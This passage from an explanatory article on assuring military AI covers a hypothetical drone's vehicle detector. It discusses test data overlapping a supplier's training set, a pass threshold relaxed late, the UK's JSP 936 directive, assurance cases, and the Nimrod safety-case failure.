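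In the second case, the supplier withholds its training data. The testers run the earlier test of 299 civilian trucks, with no errors allowed. They don't know that the supplier trained the detector on photographs of 200 of those trucks, which it now labels correctly. Its real error rate on unfamiliar trucks is 2 per cent. It would have about a 1 in 420 chance of passing if all 299 trucks were new to it, but with only 99 new ones its chance is about 1 in 7. The test report would look the same either way, and only a comparison with the training data would reveal the overlap. A buyer who cannot get those data has to test with vehicles and locations that are new to the supplier.

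In the third, officials relax the limit late. The detector mislabels 3 of 299 new trucks and fails. The drone is due in the field next month, so the programme office raises the limit from 1 to 3 per cent, and the same result now passes at the same confidence level. In the earlier example of a week with 20 armoured vehicles and 2,000 civilian trucks, a detector exactly at the new limit would mislabel 60 trucks. Fewer than one in four of its "armoured vehicle" labels would be right, compared with almost half at the old limit.

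Changing a threshold is sometimes correct, because the original figure may have been a guess or commanders may prefer an imperfect detector to none. Commanders can make that choice properly if they see the failed result and the expected number of mislabelled trucks, and if the record shows that the requirement was relaxed rather than met. If the programme office simply edits the specification, the commander who receives the drone will assume that it met the original limit.

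### The British directive and the assurance case

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, applies across British defence, so it would cover the unarmed drone that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Like the American directive, it leaves performance figures to each project, so a British detector could have the same weak threshold as an American one. However, JSP 936 requires each major defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who would be responsible for how the organisation applied the policy.

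British defence has also long relied on safety cases like those that AMLAS produces. They belong to a wider group called assurance cases, which argue from evidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. A checklist asks whether somebody completed a task, such as testing the detector in haze. An assurance case has to explain why the result of that test justifies using the drone in a particular place. Part of one for the example drone might look like this:

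| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The detector finds at least 85 per cent of armoured vehicles in haze | Several hundred passes at a test range | Every vehicle stood on the same pale ground |
| It mislabels at most 1 per cent of civilian trucks | 299 trucks without an error | The supplier trained the model on some of them |
| Operators stop relying on the boxes in fog | An exercise with planted errors | The operators knew that it was a test |

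A checklist with good records could supply the first two columns, but in the third the project must also identify what its conclusion depends on. A reviewer who reads the second row would ask for the training data, and if the supplier refused, the argument would have a visible gap. The format also suits learned components because a project can combine a proof about the flight controller, statistics about the detector and an exercise with operators, none of which would be enough alone.

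An assurance case can still become a paperwork exercise. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that it was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared the case had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and they looked for documents to confirm this.

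A project with a 30-day deadline could make the same mistake with a popular AI model, because its staff would know which conclusion their superiors expected. For the drone, the ministry could pay a separate team to argue that the detector will fail in snow, and require the officer who accepts the risk to answer that argument in writing.
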